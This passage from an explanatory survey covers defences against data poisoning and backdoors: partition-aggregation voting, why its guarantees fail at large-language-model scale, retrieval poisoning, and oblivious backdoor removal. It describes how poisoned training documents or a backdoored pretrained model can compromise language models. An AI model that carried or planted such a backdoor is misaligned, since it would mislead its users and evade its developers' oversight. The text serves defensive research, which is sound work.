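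The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only labels. All the models can then learn general features from all the pictures, without labels, and each model uses only the labels from its own group. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, this version reached 89.0 percent accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels (0.8 percent). It would suit a developer who trusts the recordings or pictures but not the company that labels them.

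Training this many models takes less time than one might expect because each uses so little data. The 50 CIFAR-10 models took about 75 minutes in total on one graphics card. After training, the developer still has to store all the models and run every one for each prediction.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) suggests that better voting schemes won't help much. If its unproven conjecture is true, partition aggregation is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided that the individual models need as little training data as possible.

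### Why the guarantee doesn't transfer to large language models

Partition aggregation can never tolerate more changes than half the number of models, even if they all agree. To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, the number in the gibberish experiment, a developer would need at least 500 models. Splitting that experiment's largest corpus of 260 billion tokens into 500 parts leaves 520 million tokens for each model. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, compared with 13 billion for the whole corpus. Models that small would probably disagree too often to produce large leads.

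Generating text is also harder to protect than choosing a label, because a model chooses every token in turn and each choice affects the next. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) describes ordinary partition aggregation as fundamentally unsuited to text generation. It introduces a version that calculates the minimum number of poisoned examples needed to make the system produce a particular harmful word or phrase. By this measure, fine-tuning on worked examples was much safer than training on pairs of better and worse answers. Fine-tuning only part of each model made the system faster but weakened the guarantee.

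Splitting the data is more realistic for fine-tuning than for pretraining, because every model can start from the same pretrained one. But the proof then covers only the fine-tuning data. If the pretrained model already has a backdoor, all the voting models inherit it. This limit also applies to models that connect pictures with text. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) seeks guarantees for adapting an existing model, which would not cover poison in the image-caption pairs used to pretrain it.

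*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) certifies the training process itself instead of a vote, but only for smaller models than voting can handle. Retrieval is an easier setting because a system can compare a few documents without training anything. *PRA-RAG* (2026) applies the same principle as Xiang and colleagues' method, combining the model's representations of small groups of retrieved texts. In its default test, one of the eight retrieved texts was poisoned.

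### Removing a backdoor without finding it

An undetectable backdoor may still be removable. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare removal to washing one's hands, which works without anyone seeing the germs. Their methods don't require the user to trust the model or look inside it, but the user does need to know something about the pattern that the correct answers follow.

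Suppose that the correct answers lie on a straight line, and that a backdoored model gives the answer 500 for the input 20. The user never asks about 20. They pick two other inputs at random, say 4 and 12, and the model answers 22 and 46. The answers rise by 3 for each unit of input, so the answer for 20 should be

$$46+3\times(20-12)=70$$

The attacker may have corrupted the answers at and around 20, but can't corrupt many others without making the model visibly inaccurate. The user repeats the procedure with other random inputs and takes the median, so a few corrupted answers don't matter. When there are many input variables, the user picks points along a line through the input in question. Small errors in the model's answers can then grow roughly in proportion to the number of variables.

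Another common defence averages the model's answers to slightly altered copies of the input. An attacker can defeat this by corrupting the answers to all nearby inputs, so the new method queries the model on inputs farther away.

The team has similar proofs for polynomials and for a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows a comparable rule for labeling photographs or answering open-ended questions correctly, so the methods can't yet clean an image classifier or a chatbot. The researchers call their results preliminary evidence that this approach could work on real systems.

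*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) suggests that no general method will cover every model. It studies defense against a randomly chosen trigger. With realistic limits on computing power, defending a model can be easier than learning its task from scratch, but defense is impossible for models complex enough that their workings can be hidden. As Kaneko points out, the attacker in that proof chooses the model's function directly, which someone who only poisons data can't do.
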